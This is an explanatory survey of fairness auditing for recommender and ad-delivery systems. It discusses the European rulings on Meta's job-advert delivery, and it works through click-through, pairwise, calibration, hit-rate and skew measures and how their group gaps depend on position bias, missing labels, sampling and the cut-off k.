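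On Facebook, the Domino's advert reached proportionally more men and the Instacart advert more women. The researchers found the same pattern in pairs of adverts for software engineers and for sales staff. They found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a large platform can deliver job adverts without it.

The design rules out differences in qualifications as an explanation, but not differences in taste. Women might click more readily on an Instacart advert because they know the company better, and an algorithm that maximises clicks would learn this. Facebook has defended its system in similar terms, telling Global Witness that it tries to show people the adverts they will be most interested in. Two European equality bodies have now ruled on the disagreement described earlier, over whether predicted interest is a good enough reason to show women and men different jobs.

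### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

Both cases concern indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Complainants can use statistics to establish a presumption of discrimination, without having to prove how the algorithm works. The company must then refute that presumption.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025, in Opinion 2025-17, that Meta Ireland had discriminated by gender in showing job adverts to Dutch Facebook users. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarise the ruling in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect discrimination*. According to their summary, the institute held that Global Witness's tests had created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had failed to refute. It also held that Meta has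 a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract any it finds.

MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that Meta accepted that the algorithm can use gender as an input and did not dispute that this could promote stereotypes. Meta publicly replied that it doesn't allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender. This doesn't address the complaint, because Global Witness had not asked for gender targeting and the skew arose in delivery.

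The French decision, number 2025-182, followed on 10 October 2025. The Défenseur des droits found that the test results raised a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, and recommended that the platform make its job advertising non-discriminatory within three months. Its reasoning resembles conditional utility parity more than overall parity. It counted separate harms without offsetting one against another: men lose opportunities in jobs held mostly by women, women lose opportunities in jobs held mostly by men, and women may lose further if the jobs held mostly by men pay better.

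Meta disagreed with the decision and was assessing its options, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The three months ended in early 2026. Neither the French body's decisions nor the Dutch institute's rulings are legally binding, but if a company ignores a recommendation, the French body can issue a formal demand and then a public report that names the company.

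Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with a lawyer for one of the Dutch complainants, describes both findings as they were first made and mentions no later change to the algorithm in either country. Meta argued throughout the Dutch case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The complainants also alleged age discrimination, but the institute did not find any.

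### The American settlement

In the United States, the dispute began with advertisers' choices. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by gender or race from job and housing adverts, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). Facebook took two and a half years to remove the feature. The federal housing department then alleged that the delivery algorithm was excluding people even when advertisers had not chosen to exclude anyone.

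Meta settled a related case with the Justice Department in 2022 and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the system compares the make-up of each advert's actual audience with that of its eligible audience. If men are over-represented, it changes the bidding to slow delivery to men, speed up delivery to women, or both. The bidding does not use gender directly, but if the system succeeds, the effect is much the same as if it did.

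The settlement requires the system only for housing adverts, where the permitted variance between the two audiences is 10%. Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit adverts. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that, in tests, the system brought the variance below 10% for housing adverts but not for job or credit adverts. Meta appears to apply looser limits where it has no legal obligation. Court oversight of the settlement was due to end in June 2026, a year after that evaluation, so the results do not show how Meta has run the system since.

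A limit on variance also permits levelling down. Suppose men and women are equally represented in the eligible audience, and a job advert reaches 8,000 men and 2,000 women. The platform could change this to 5,000 of each or to 2,000 of each. Both results have zero variance, but in the second, 6,000 fewer men see the advert and no more women do. Auditors can tell the two apart only if the platform publishes the number of people reached in each group as well as each group's share of the total.

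## Click-through rates by user group

An advert can reach equal numbers of women and men and still interest one group more than the other. To judge interest, sites rely mostly on clicks, which they log in huge numbers at little cost. The usual measure is the click-through rate at a cut-off k:

CTR@k = clicks on the first k items / opportunities to click

Sites count opportunities to click in different ways. Suppose a job site serves a list of five vacancies on each of 1,000 visits. Users scroll far enough to bring 3,000 of the 5,000 vacancies into view, and they click 240 times.

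| Denominator | What counts as an opportunity | CTR@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Items served | Every vacancy in the first five places | 240 / 5,000 = 0.048 |
| Items viewed | Every vacancy that came into view | 240 / 3,000 = 0.080 |
| Sessions | Every visit | 240 / 1,000 = 0.240 |

The session figure is an average number of clicks per visit, so it can exceed 1. The phrase "clicks per impression" is ambiguous. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) defines a search impression as one view of a whole results page, so a page of ten results counts as one impression rather than ten.

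### The examination model

The examination model accounts for position bias by splitting the chance of a click into two parts:

P(click on the item at rank r) = P(user looks at rank r) × P(item appeals once seen)

*Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) credits the idea to Richardson. The first factor falls as r increases.

Suppose every item appeals with probability 0.1 to everyone who sees it, but group B looks less far down the list than group A.

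| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Items seen per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that group A looks | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Chance that group B looks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.93 |

Group A clicks 3.3 × 0.1 = 0.33 times per list and group B clicks 0.193 times.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| CTR@1, per item served | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CTR@5, per item served | 0.066 | 0.039 |
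| CTR@5, per item viewed | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Clicks per session (one list each) | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The recommendations are equally good for both groups, but CTR@5 per item served is about 40% lower for group B. The gap disappears when the rate is calculated only over items that users viewed.

A site can log which items were on the screen, but not which ones the user looked at. If all five items fit on one screen, the log marks them all as viewed and the gap between groups returns. Counting only viewed items can also hide bad service. If group B stops early because its lists have been poor after the second item, its low viewing rate is a sign of the problem, but the click-through rate leaves it out.

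An auditor who can estimate how likely each group is to look at a given rank can correct the click-through rates for the difference. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) weights each click by 1 divided by the chance that a user looks at that rank. In the example, a click at rank 5 counts as 2.5 clicks for group A and about 17 for group B, and the corrected rate is 0.10 for both.

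This works only if each group has its own estimates. If the auditor applied group A's chances of looking to everyone, group B's corrected rate would be 0.049, and its lists would seem half as appealing as they are. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) describes a version of the model in which the chance of looking at each rank below the first also depends on context, and an auditor could use the user's group as that context. However, the method estimates each rank's chance relative to the first rank, so if one group often ignores the whole list, the correction will count its missing clicks as a lack of appeal.

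The model is also a simplification. In an alternative, the cascade model, users read from the top and stop at the first click. A better first item then reduces clicks on everything below it, so a group with excellent first recommendations could have a lower CTR@5 than a group that has to look further down the list.

### What a raw gap mixes together

A difference in CTR between two user groups can come from any of the following, and usually from several at once:

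- Recommendation quality, which is what the auditor wants to measure.
- Clicking habits, such as opening many vacancies to compare them.
- Screen size. A phone might show two items at a time and a laptop eight, so a group that mostly uses phones may look at fewer ranks.
- Clickbait. A sensational title attracts clicks that people regret, so a group whose lists contain more of them can appear better served.
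- Who stays on the platform. Suppose half of a group clicks on 2% of items and the other half on 10%, for an average of 6%. If the dissatisfied half leaves, the group's CTR rises to 10% without any improvement in its lists.

Mehrotra and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes in an audit of the search engine Bing. They analyzed 32 million views of results pages by 4 million American users over two weeks in February 2016, and grouped the users by self-reported age and gender. They included only views on desktop and laptop computers, so that phone use could not explain a gap.

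One study compared user groups on four measures: clicks per page, clicks followed by more than 30 seconds on the chosen page, how often people rephrased their search, and a model's estimate of satisfaction. Older users had better results than younger ones on all four, while men and women hardly differed.

But the age groups searched for different things. Navigational searches, in which people look for a particular website, made up 30% of older users' searches and 13% of younger users'. Younger users also typed rare queries more often. The researchers therefore compared people who had made the same navigational search, received the same top results and ended on the same result. In the remaining 1.2 million page views, most of the difference between age groups disappeared.

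The matched comparison is more reliable, but it covers mostly popular searches, which search engines tend to handle well. If Bing served younger people badly on rare queries, this comparison would not show it. In a separate comparison, which used pairs of page views for the same query and counted only large differences, older users were slightly more satisfied. The researchers found a similar pattern at a competing search engine and suspect that it reflects remaining differences between the age groups rather than a fault common to both companies.

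For example, if older people read more slowly, they will more often pass the 30-second mark on a page they don't find useful.

Matching is harder for a recommender, because users type no query and seldom receive identical lists. An auditor can still compare women and men who saw the same item at the same rank on the same kind of device. This controls for much of the situation but leaves out the recommender's main task, choosing who sees the item.

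### What a randomised comparison can separate

The site assigns the two versions in an A/B test at random, so if the test is large enough, a difference in click-through rate between the versions within one group is caused by the ranking model.

Comparing the size of that effect between groups is harder. Suppose a new model raises the appeal of every item in the earlier example from 0.10 to 0.12. CTR@5 per item served rises from 0.066 to 0.079 for group A and from 0.039 to 0.046 for group B. Both groups gain 20%, but the gap between them grows from 0.027 to 0.033 because group A sees more of the improved items. An auditor who looked only at the absolute gap would conclude that the new model favours group A.

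Randomly swapping items between ranks shows how much rank affects clicks. Doing this separately for each group gives the estimates needed to correct for position bias. Showing everyone random items instead of recommendations gives a baseline for how each group responds.

| Invented click-through rates | Random vacancies | Recommended vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4% | 8% |
| Men | 2% | 6% |

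Here the gap of two percentage points exists even without the recommender, which adds four points to each group's rate. People could still disagree about whether this is equal service, since the recommender doubles women's rate and triples men's. The experiment also doesn't show why women click on more random vacancies. They might click more readily on anything, or the catalogue might contain more jobs that suit them. Randomising the lists doesn't show whether a click was worth making either. Measuring that requires a later outcome, such as an application or a hire.

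### Singh and Joachims's click-based test

Some of the best-known fairness tests based on clicks compare groups of items, or of people who appear in lists, instead of groups of users. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, start from the examination model. They define a group's expected CTR as the average, over its items, of the chance that users look at the item times its relevance. Their "disparate impact" constraint then requires:

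CTR of group 1 / average relevance of group 1 = CTR of group 2 / average relevance of group 2

One of their examples has six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, where 0.81 means that 81% of employers would find that applicant relevant. The three women have 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. Ranking by relevance puts the men in the first three places. If the chance that an employer looks at each position follows the NDCG weights, the expected CTR is 0.57 for men and 0.30 for women. The men's expected CTR is nearly double the women's, although their average relevance is only 0.03 higher. Dividing CTR by average relevance gives 0.71 for men and 0.39 for women, a ratio of 1.8, but the constraint requires a ratio of 1.

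The divided figure is the chance that an employer looks at an applicant whom that employer would find relevant. The constraint is thus a form of equal opportunity, applied to being looked at rather than to being in the top k. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) objects to the name "disparate impact" because the legal term refers to a departure from equal rates between groups, whereas this measure adjusts for relevance.

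The test assumes the auditor knows each item's true relevance. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that in practice a site must estimate relevance, often from clicks that position bias has distorted. If employers have rarely seen women's profiles and the site treats the missing clicks as a sign of low relevance, a low CTR for women will pass the test as fair.

### Pairwise fairness

*Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares two items at a time, which avoids the need to know relevance. Pairwise accuracy is the probability that the recommender scores an item the user clicked above one they did not, when both were candidates for the same request. Pairwise fairness requires this probability to be the same whichever group the clicked item belongs to.

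To limit the influence of clickbait, they compare only clicks that led to the same amount of later engagement, such as time spent or a purchase. They also distinguish pairs within one item group from pairs that mix two groups. Suppose there are three items of type A and three of type B:

| Ranking | Clicked item | All pairs | Same-type pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 | A1 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
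| A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 | B1 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

Overall accuracy is the same in both rows. But in the second row, every A item ranks above the B item the user wanted, and only the mixed pairs show this.

Beutel and colleagues collected their data from a large live recommender at Google. For a small share of requests, they picked two candidates at random and showed them in second and third place in random order, so that neither had a systematic advantage from its position. When a user clicked one of the two, they checked whether the ranking model had scored it higher than the other. They compared the results for a sensitive subgroup, about 0.2% of all items, with those for the other items, before and after adding a penalty for unequal accuracy to the model's training.

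| Advantage of other items in pairwise accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Pairs from the same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Mixed pairs | 35.6% | 2.6% |

The percentages are relative. Before the change, the model's accuracy in mixed pairs was 35.6% higher when the clicked item came from outside the subgroup. This gap is the most worrying result, because the model ranked subgroup items too low even for users who preferred them. The gap within groups seems mostly harmless. Subgroup items resemble one another and so are harder to rank, and the gap disappeared when the researchers removed very similar pairs. Part of the improvement in mixed pairs came from lower accuracy for the other items, although overall engagement hardly changed in most live tests.

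These gaps are between items, but Beutel and colleagues note that an auditor can extend the method to users by calculating every figure separately for each user group. The auditor could then check, for example, whether the model picks the vacancy a woman clicks as reliably as the one a man clicks. An advantage over CTR is that people who seldom click contribute fewer pairs, but this does not lower the accuracy on those pairs.

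However, both items in each pair have already passed the retrieval step. If retrieval drops most engineering jobs for women, the ranking model can order the remaining jobs perfectly and pass the test.

### Missing labels

As in offline tests, ordinary logs hold no responses to items the site never showed. Researchers call these absent responses missing labels. If a job site shows a woman ten vacancies and she likes two, the log records those two but not the 30 others she would have liked. Logs therefore make the existing recommender look better than it is, especially for a group whose suitable items it often misses. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) warns that models trained on such logs tend to repeat past recommendations and can neglect the special interests of subgroups.

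Dong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Fairness in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems with Missing Labels*, studied the problem at TikTok. Their groups are the creators of videos, and the quantity they compare is:

U = P(TikTok recommends the video | the user would like it, creator's group)

They measure unfairness as the standard deviation of U across groups divided by its average.

They prove that ordinary logs cannot determine this figure. In their example, a site recommends 100 videos from each of two groups, and users like them all. If users would have liked no other videos, U is 1 for both groups and unfairness is 0. If they would also have liked 100 videos from the first group that the site never showed, U is 0.5 for the first group and 1 for the second, and the paper's formula gives an unfairness of 1/3 (the paper prints 2/3). The logs are identical in both cases.

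Predicting the missing responses with a model doesn't solve the problem. Two models can make the same predictions for every video that users saw and different predictions for the rest, and the log contains no responses to the unseen videos that we could use to check which model is right.

### Random traffic at TikTok

The remedy that Dong and colleagues propose is random traffic. For a tiny share of requests, typically under one in a thousand, the site recommends videos drawn at random from the whole pool. The responses show what people like when the recommender has not selected for them. For each creator group, the auditor then calculates:

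- P = the share of random recommendations that come from the group and that users like
- Q = the same share among ordinary recommendations

By Bayes' theorem, U equals Q / P times the overall chance that the site recommends any given video to any given user. That chance is almost impossible to measure, but it is the same for every group, so it cancels out when the auditor compares groups. Suppose liked videos by young creators are 2% of random recommendations and 10% of ordinary ones, and those by older creators are 2% and 8%. The ratios are 5 and 4, so a suitable video by an older creator is 80% as likely to reach the user as one by a young creator. The unfairness score is 0.5 / 4.5, or 11.1%.

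Dong and colleagues use a threshold of 11.1% because it corresponds to the "80% rule", a common benchmark under which the worse-off group's rate should be at least 80% of the better-off group's. They applied the method to recommendations in Japan from 18 April to 1 May 2024, using 150,000 ordinary records a day and 300,000 random ones in total. They counted a user as liking a video if the user pressed "like", shared it, downloaded it, followed the creator, watched to the end or watched for a long time.

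In the study, unfairness between creators aged 18 to 24 and all others was significantly below the threshold on every day except 25 April, when the estimate was below the threshold but not significantly so. The younger creators had the advantage.

The method's estimated bias was below 3%, with no consistent direction. The researchers estimated this by resampling the same data, which tests the calculation but not whether the six responses capture what people want. For example, a short video is easier to watch to the end. Their error bound implies that halving the error takes about four times as many records, and simulations showed larger errors when liked items were rarer. This matters for small groups, because a site can't greatly increase random traffic without giving many people poor recommendations.

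Dong and colleagues state that their analysis also applies when the group depends on the user. U would then compare the chance that an item a woman would like reaches her with the same chance for a man. Their published results cover only groups of creators.

### Later work on logged and random recommendations

*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared logs of ordinary and random recommendations in KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which sometimes replaced one video in a list with a random one. For the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, people watched 34% of a video on average in ordinary recommendations and 13% in random ones. Who is shown a video, and in what setting, can therefore greatly change how appealing it appears.

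They then ranked 38 video categories by average response. The ordinary and random rankings agreed fairly well for watching time, with a correlation of 0.78, but less well for clicks, where the correlation was 0.44 and only six of the top ten categories matched. Subtracting each user's average response to remove the effect of clicking habits lowered the click correlation to 0.39.

Learning a separate correction for each category worked better than using a single correction for all of them. Each correction was the difference between ordinary and random watching time, estimated over nine days and applied to the following eight. The average error fell from 0.185 to 0.025 with separate corrections and to 0.053 with a single one. A site could try the same with user groups, although KuaiRand doesn't record each video's position, so position bias can't be separated out.

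*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) estimates the gap between two groups under a new recommender before a site launches it. Plain estimates from old logs are badly biased if the new system chooses very different items. The paper uses a doubly robust estimator, which starts from a model's predicted responses and corrects them with the model's errors on logged items. Items that the new system would show more often than the old one get more weight. If the old system showed a vacancy to 5% of women and the new one would show it to 50%, each logged response counts ten times. If no woman saw a vacancy, there is no response to reweight, so the method reduces the need for random traffic but doesn't remove it.

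### Calibration of click predictions

Many recommenders rank items by how likely they predict a user is to click. The predictions are calibrated if, for example, items with a prediction of 0.10 get clicks 10% of the time. Predictions can be calibrated overall but not for each group. Suppose a model predicts 0.10 for 10,000 items shown to women and 10,000 shown to men. If women click on 1,200 and men on 800, the overall rate is 10%, but the model underestimates women's click rate and overestimates men's.

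Whether underestimating women's click-through rates harms anyone depends on how the site uses the predictions. If every prediction for women is too low by the same proportion, the order of each woman's list stays the same. But if the site sends an alert only when the prediction exceeds 0.11, women will miss alerts for jobs they would click on 12% of the time. Underestimates can also affect advertising auctions, where the predicted chance of a click often helps decide which advert wins. *MCGrad* (2025) concerns multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated for many overlapping groups at once, such as women, people under 30 and women under 30.

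Equal calibration doesn't guarantee equally good lists. Suppose a model accurately predicts each man's interest in each vacancy, but predicts women's average click rate for every woman and every vacancy. The predictions are calibrated for both groups, yet they can't be used to rank suitable vacancies above unsuitable ones for women. Beutel and colleagues prove a similar result for item groups. A model that gives every item its group's average click rate is calibrated for each group but always ranks one group above the other. An audit of calibration therefore also needs an accuracy measure.

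Calibration can also worsen between scoring and display. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used judges' ratings instead of clicks to check predictions at Microsoft Ads of whether an advert was relevant to a search. In two regions, the average calibration error was 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points when the model produced its scores, but 7.8 and 8.1 points after later filters had removed some adverts. The model had not changed, but among adverts with similar scores, the filters had kept those that were relevant less often than the scores implied.

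The researchers reproduced the effect with click predictions on public advertising data. When the filter used information that the click model lacked, the calibration error among the remaining adverts rose to about 7 or 8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 when adverts were removed at random. Refitting the predictions on the remaining adverts removed most of the error.

Somani and colleagues did not break down their results by user group. But if a filter removes different kinds of items for women and men, predictions that were equally well calibrated for both groups before filtering may not be afterwards. An auditor should therefore test each group's calibration both where the model produces the predictions and where the site uses them.

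## Why the result depends on k

An auditor who compares two user groups at k = 5 and again at k = 10 can get opposite answers from the same lists. The reason is mostly arithmetic, and it is easiest to see when the test hides exactly one item per user. All that matters about each user is then the rank that the recommender gives the hidden item. The user counts as a hit at cut-off k if that rank is k or better, so for a group:

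HR@k = the share of users whose held-out item ranks k or better

*On Sampling Top-K Recommendation Evaluation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a cumulative distribution, a running total that ends at 1. Its graph rises in steps and never falls, because a longer list contains everything in a shorter one. The gap at k is the vertical distance between the two groups' graphs at that point.

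### Two hit-rate curves that cross

Suppose a recommender ranks a catalogue of 100 items for ten users in each of two groups, and places their held-out items at these ranks:

- Group A: 1, 1, 2, 3, 12, 30, 40, 60, 80, 90
- Group B: 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 15, 20, 25

Four users in group A find their item in the first three places, while five would have to look to thirtieth place or beyond. Nobody in group B gets a very good or very bad result.

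| k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's hit rate | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Group B's hit rate | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap (A minus B) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |

Group A is 0.3 ahead at k = 5, the groups are level at k = 8, and group B is 0.2 ahead at k = 10. If one version of the site shows five items and another shows ten, auditors would correctly find group B worse served on the first and group A worse served on the second.

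At k = 100 the list is the full ranking, which includes every held-out item, so the gap must be zero. A small gap at a large cut-off may therefore mean only that the list covers most of the catalogue.

The gaps at all the cut-offs also have a fixed sum. In a catalogue of N items, a user whose item has rank r is a hit at every cut-off from r to N, which is N + 1 − r cut-offs. Averaging over a group gives:

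sum of HR@k over all k = N + 1 − mean rank

The sum of the gaps is therefore the difference in mean rank. Group A's mean rank is 31.9 and group B's is 11.5, so the gaps add up to −20.4. By mean rank, group B is served far better. But the first eight cut-offs contribute 1.8 to this sum and the other 92 contribute −22.2, so the result depends almost entirely on parts of the list that few people would reach.

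Group A has a higher NDCG@10 than group B (0.313 against 0.203), although group B has the higher hit rate at the same cut-off. All six of B's hits are in fourth place or lower, where they add little to the score, while A's four hits are in the first three places. Group A has the higher NDCG at every cut-off, and for the full ranking the scores are 0.427 for A and 0.300 for B.

### Differences and ratios as the list grows

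Even when the curves don't cross, the gap can appear to widen or narrow with k, depending on whether the auditor measures it as a difference or a ratio. The hit rates in this table are invented.

| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's hit rate | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Men's hit rate | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Ratio of hit rates (women / men) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
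| Ratio of miss rates (women / men) | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.20 |

From k = 1 to k = 50, the difference in hit rates between the groups grows fivefold. The ratio of hit rates moves closer to 1, while the ratio of miss rates moves further from 1. An auditor applying the 80% rule to hit rates would fail this recommender at k = 1 and k = 10 but pass it at k = 50.

At k = 1 hits are rare, so a difference of two users in a hundred can make one group's hit rate double the other's while their miss rates stay nearly equal. As the list grows, misses become rare, and the ratio of miss rates becomes more sensitive than the ratio of hit rates. If the difference between the groups' rates and the ratio move in opposite directions, an auditor who reports only one of them can make a longer list look fairer or less fair than a short one. Publishing both groups' hit rates avoids this because readers can then calculate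 both figures.

Other measures also change with k, for different reasons. The highest possible recall and precision depend on k and on the number of relevant items, and click-through rate per item served usually falls as the list gets longer.

### Short lists and skew

Skew compares a group's share of the list with a target share, and a short list allows only a few shares. In a list of five, a group can have 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the places. If its target is 30%, no list of five can match it. A list with one member of the group has a skew of −0.41, and a list with two has a skew of 0.29.

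Chance also has more effect on short lists. Suppose a site fills every place at random from a large pool in which 30% of the candidates are women. The probability that a list of five includes no women is 0.7⁵, or 17%.

| k | Closest possible share to 30% | Chance of no women | Chance that women get at most half their target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% or 40% | 17% | 17% |
| 10 | 30% | 3% | 15% |
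| 20 | 30% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 100 | 30% | Almost zero | Less than 0.1% |

A single list of five without women is therefore weak evidence of bias. Skew is also undefined for such a list, and leaving these lists out distorts the average. Among random lists of five that include at least one woman, women's average skew is 0.08, so an unbiased process appears to favour them slightly.

These effects are stronger for smaller groups. In the code-reviewer data that Mohajer and colleagues used, women were 6 of the 70 reviewers on GetSentry. A random list of four reviewers would include no women 69% of the time, and a random list of ten 38% of the time. Women's very low average skew at k = 4 on GetSentry is therefore weak evidence of bias.

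Long lists have the opposite problem if the target is each group's share of the candidate pool. Once the list contains the whole pool, the shares match and skew is zero regardless of how the list is ranked. In the next example, 60 of the 200 people who match a recruiter's search are women, but the ranking puts most of the women in the second half.

| k | Women in the top k | Skew, target from the pool (30%) | Skew, target from national statistics (45%) |
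|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −1.10 | −1.50 |
| 50 | 10 | −0.41 | −0.81 |
| 100 | 25 | −0.18 | −0.59 |
| 200 | 60 | 0 | −0.41 |

When the target comes from the pool, skew is bound to rise from −1.10 to 0, so the rise doesn't mean that the ranking treats women better further down. With the outside target, skew settles at −0.41, which measures how far the pool differs from the workforce.

Skew is hard to compare across cut-offs because chance matters less in longer lists and because longer lists include more of the pool. Some of the rise in average MinSkew that Behzad and colleagues found on LinkedIn between k = 25 and k = 100 would therefore happen in any search. Their shuffled lists give a fairer baseline for each cut-off.

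### Ranking against a sample of the catalogue

The k in a published result may not be a cut-off in a ranking of the whole catalogue. To save computing time, many researchers rank the held-out item against only a random sample of items, often 100, and check whether it reaches the top ten of that small set. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, a short version of Krichene and Rendle's 2020 paper, shows that this changes what the metric means.

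Suppose the catalogue has n items and the recommender ranks the held-out item r-th among them. A randomly sampled item then ranks above it with probability (r − 1) / (n − 1). If the evaluator samples m items, the expected number above it is m times that probability. Working backwards from a rank in the sample gives an estimate of the rank in the catalogue:

estimated rank = 1 + (n − 1) × (rank in the sample − 1) / m

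An item that places tenth among 100 sampled items from a catalogue of 10,000 has an estimated rank of 1 + 9,999 × 9 / 100, or about 900, in the full catalogue. A hit rate "at 10" in such a test is therefore roughly a hit rate at 900. This cut-off is not exact, because an item that truly ranks 500th has a 97% chance of reaching the top ten of the sample, one that ranks 900th has a 59% chance, and one that ranks 1,500th has a 6% chance.

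With 100 sampled items, the top ten always corresponds to roughly the top 9% of the catalogue, so the effective list gets longer as the catalogue grows.

| Catalogue | Sampled items | What the "top 10" roughly covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,706 films (MovieLens 1M) | 99 | Top 340 |
| 8,713 groceries (Amazon) | 100 | Top 785 |
| 10,000 items | 100 | Top 900 |
| 10,000 items | 30 | Top 3,000 |

The grocery row shows the test that Li and colleagues used in their audit of active and inactive shoppers, so their NDCG@10 gaps don't measure differences in the first ten groceries a shopper would see. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026) audits tests with even smaller samples, in which each held-out item is ranked against only 30 others. At that size, even a random ranking would have a hit rate of about 0.32 at k = 10.

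Tied scores are another source of uncertainty about rank in that study. Some simple scores give many items the same value, and the study's data files list the held-out item first. If the software leaves tied items in their original order, the held-out item ranks above everything it ties with, which raises the hit rate even though the predictions are no better.

*Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) gives an example in which sampling reverses the result. The example compares recommenders, but the same numbers could describe two groups of five users with one recommender and 10,000 items.

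| | True ranks of the held-out items | HR@10, whole catalogue | Average HR@10, 99 sampled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Second group | 2, 212, 743, 1,548, 5,342 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Only the second group has anyone whose item is in the real top ten, yet the first group scores far higher on the sampled test. Repeating the test would not help, because the error comes from what the test measures rather than from chance. In Rendle's example, which includes a third recommender, recall at 10 is reliable only once the sample includes about 5,000 of the 10,000 items.

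Li, Jin and colleagues are more optimistic about sampling. They prove that if one hit-rate curve is at least as high as another at every cut-off, its expected sampled curve is too. They also found that on public datasets such as MovieLens 1M, the recommenders with the highest sampled hit rates also had the highest hit rates from the full ranking at the matching, much larger cut-off. This is compatible with Krichene and Rendle's warning, because a sampled hit rate can be accurate for the top 340 films but misleading for the top ten. In a group audit, sampling can be trusted to show the direction of a gap if the groups' curves never cross, but checking this requires the full ranking.

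An auditor can correct sampled results by converting each rank with the formula above before calculating the measure. Krichene and Rendle report that corrected measures identified the better recommender more often than uncorrected ones but had more random variation. But no correction can recover detail that the sample lacks. With 100 sampled items and a catalogue of 10,000, first place converts to rank 1 and second place to rank 101, so an item counts as in the top ten only if no sampled item beats it. An item that truly ranks 100th would be counted in the top ten 37% of the time. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) studies better corrections but says that even the best may not give accurate top-k results.

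On public data, computing time is a poor reason not to rank every item. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) reports ranking all 172,756 items in a shopping dataset for 887,369 test cases in 205 seconds on one graphics processor. If a dataset is too large for that, the paper recommends testing fewer cases instead of fewer items. In a group audit, testing fewer users makes the hit rates less certain, but k is still a cut-off in the ranking of all items.

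### What studies at several cut-offs have found

On real data, which of two recommenders performs better can change with k. *Widespread Flaws* plots recall against list length for pairs of models on three shopping datasets, and some of the curves cross more than once. Measuring recall on a sample of items instead of the full ranking moves the crossings towards shorter lists, where they affect the cut-offs that researchers usually report. On one dataset, a model was 8.1% ahead of another in recall at 20 with the full ranking, but 4.7% behind with 100 sampled items. On another, a 49.5% lead in recall at 1 became a 1.6% deficit. Krichene and Rendle describe a similar pattern on MovieLens, where one recommender was the best in the top ten but did worse further down.

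There is much less evidence for user groups. Li and colleagues measured gaps on top-ten lists, EvalRS used k = 100, and *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026), a study of language models as recommenders, defines the gap between demographic groups as a difference in HR@10. Each audit used only one cut-off, so none could have detected a reversal between user groups. The ten-user example shows that a reversal is mathematically possible, but these audits do not show how often one happens on real data. A reversal would be most likely where one group is divided, for instance between people with mainstream taste, whose items rank very high, and people whose taste the recommender hardly captures.

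The published work on several cut-offs deals mainly with groups of items and with individual items. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, argue that equal exposure over a whole ranking is little use when decision-makers act only on the top of it. In their measure, each item's exposure is a share of attention calculated from the model's scores, and the shares of all the items add up to 1. Then, for each group of items:

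top-K exposure = exposure of the group's items in the top K / number of items in the group

The disparity is the difference between two groups. To see how it can change, suppose each group has four items. The first group's items have exposures of 0.35, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and the second group's items have exposures of 0.125 each.

| K | First group | Second group | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.088 | 0 | First group |
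| 5 | 0.088 | 0.125 | Second group |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | Neither |

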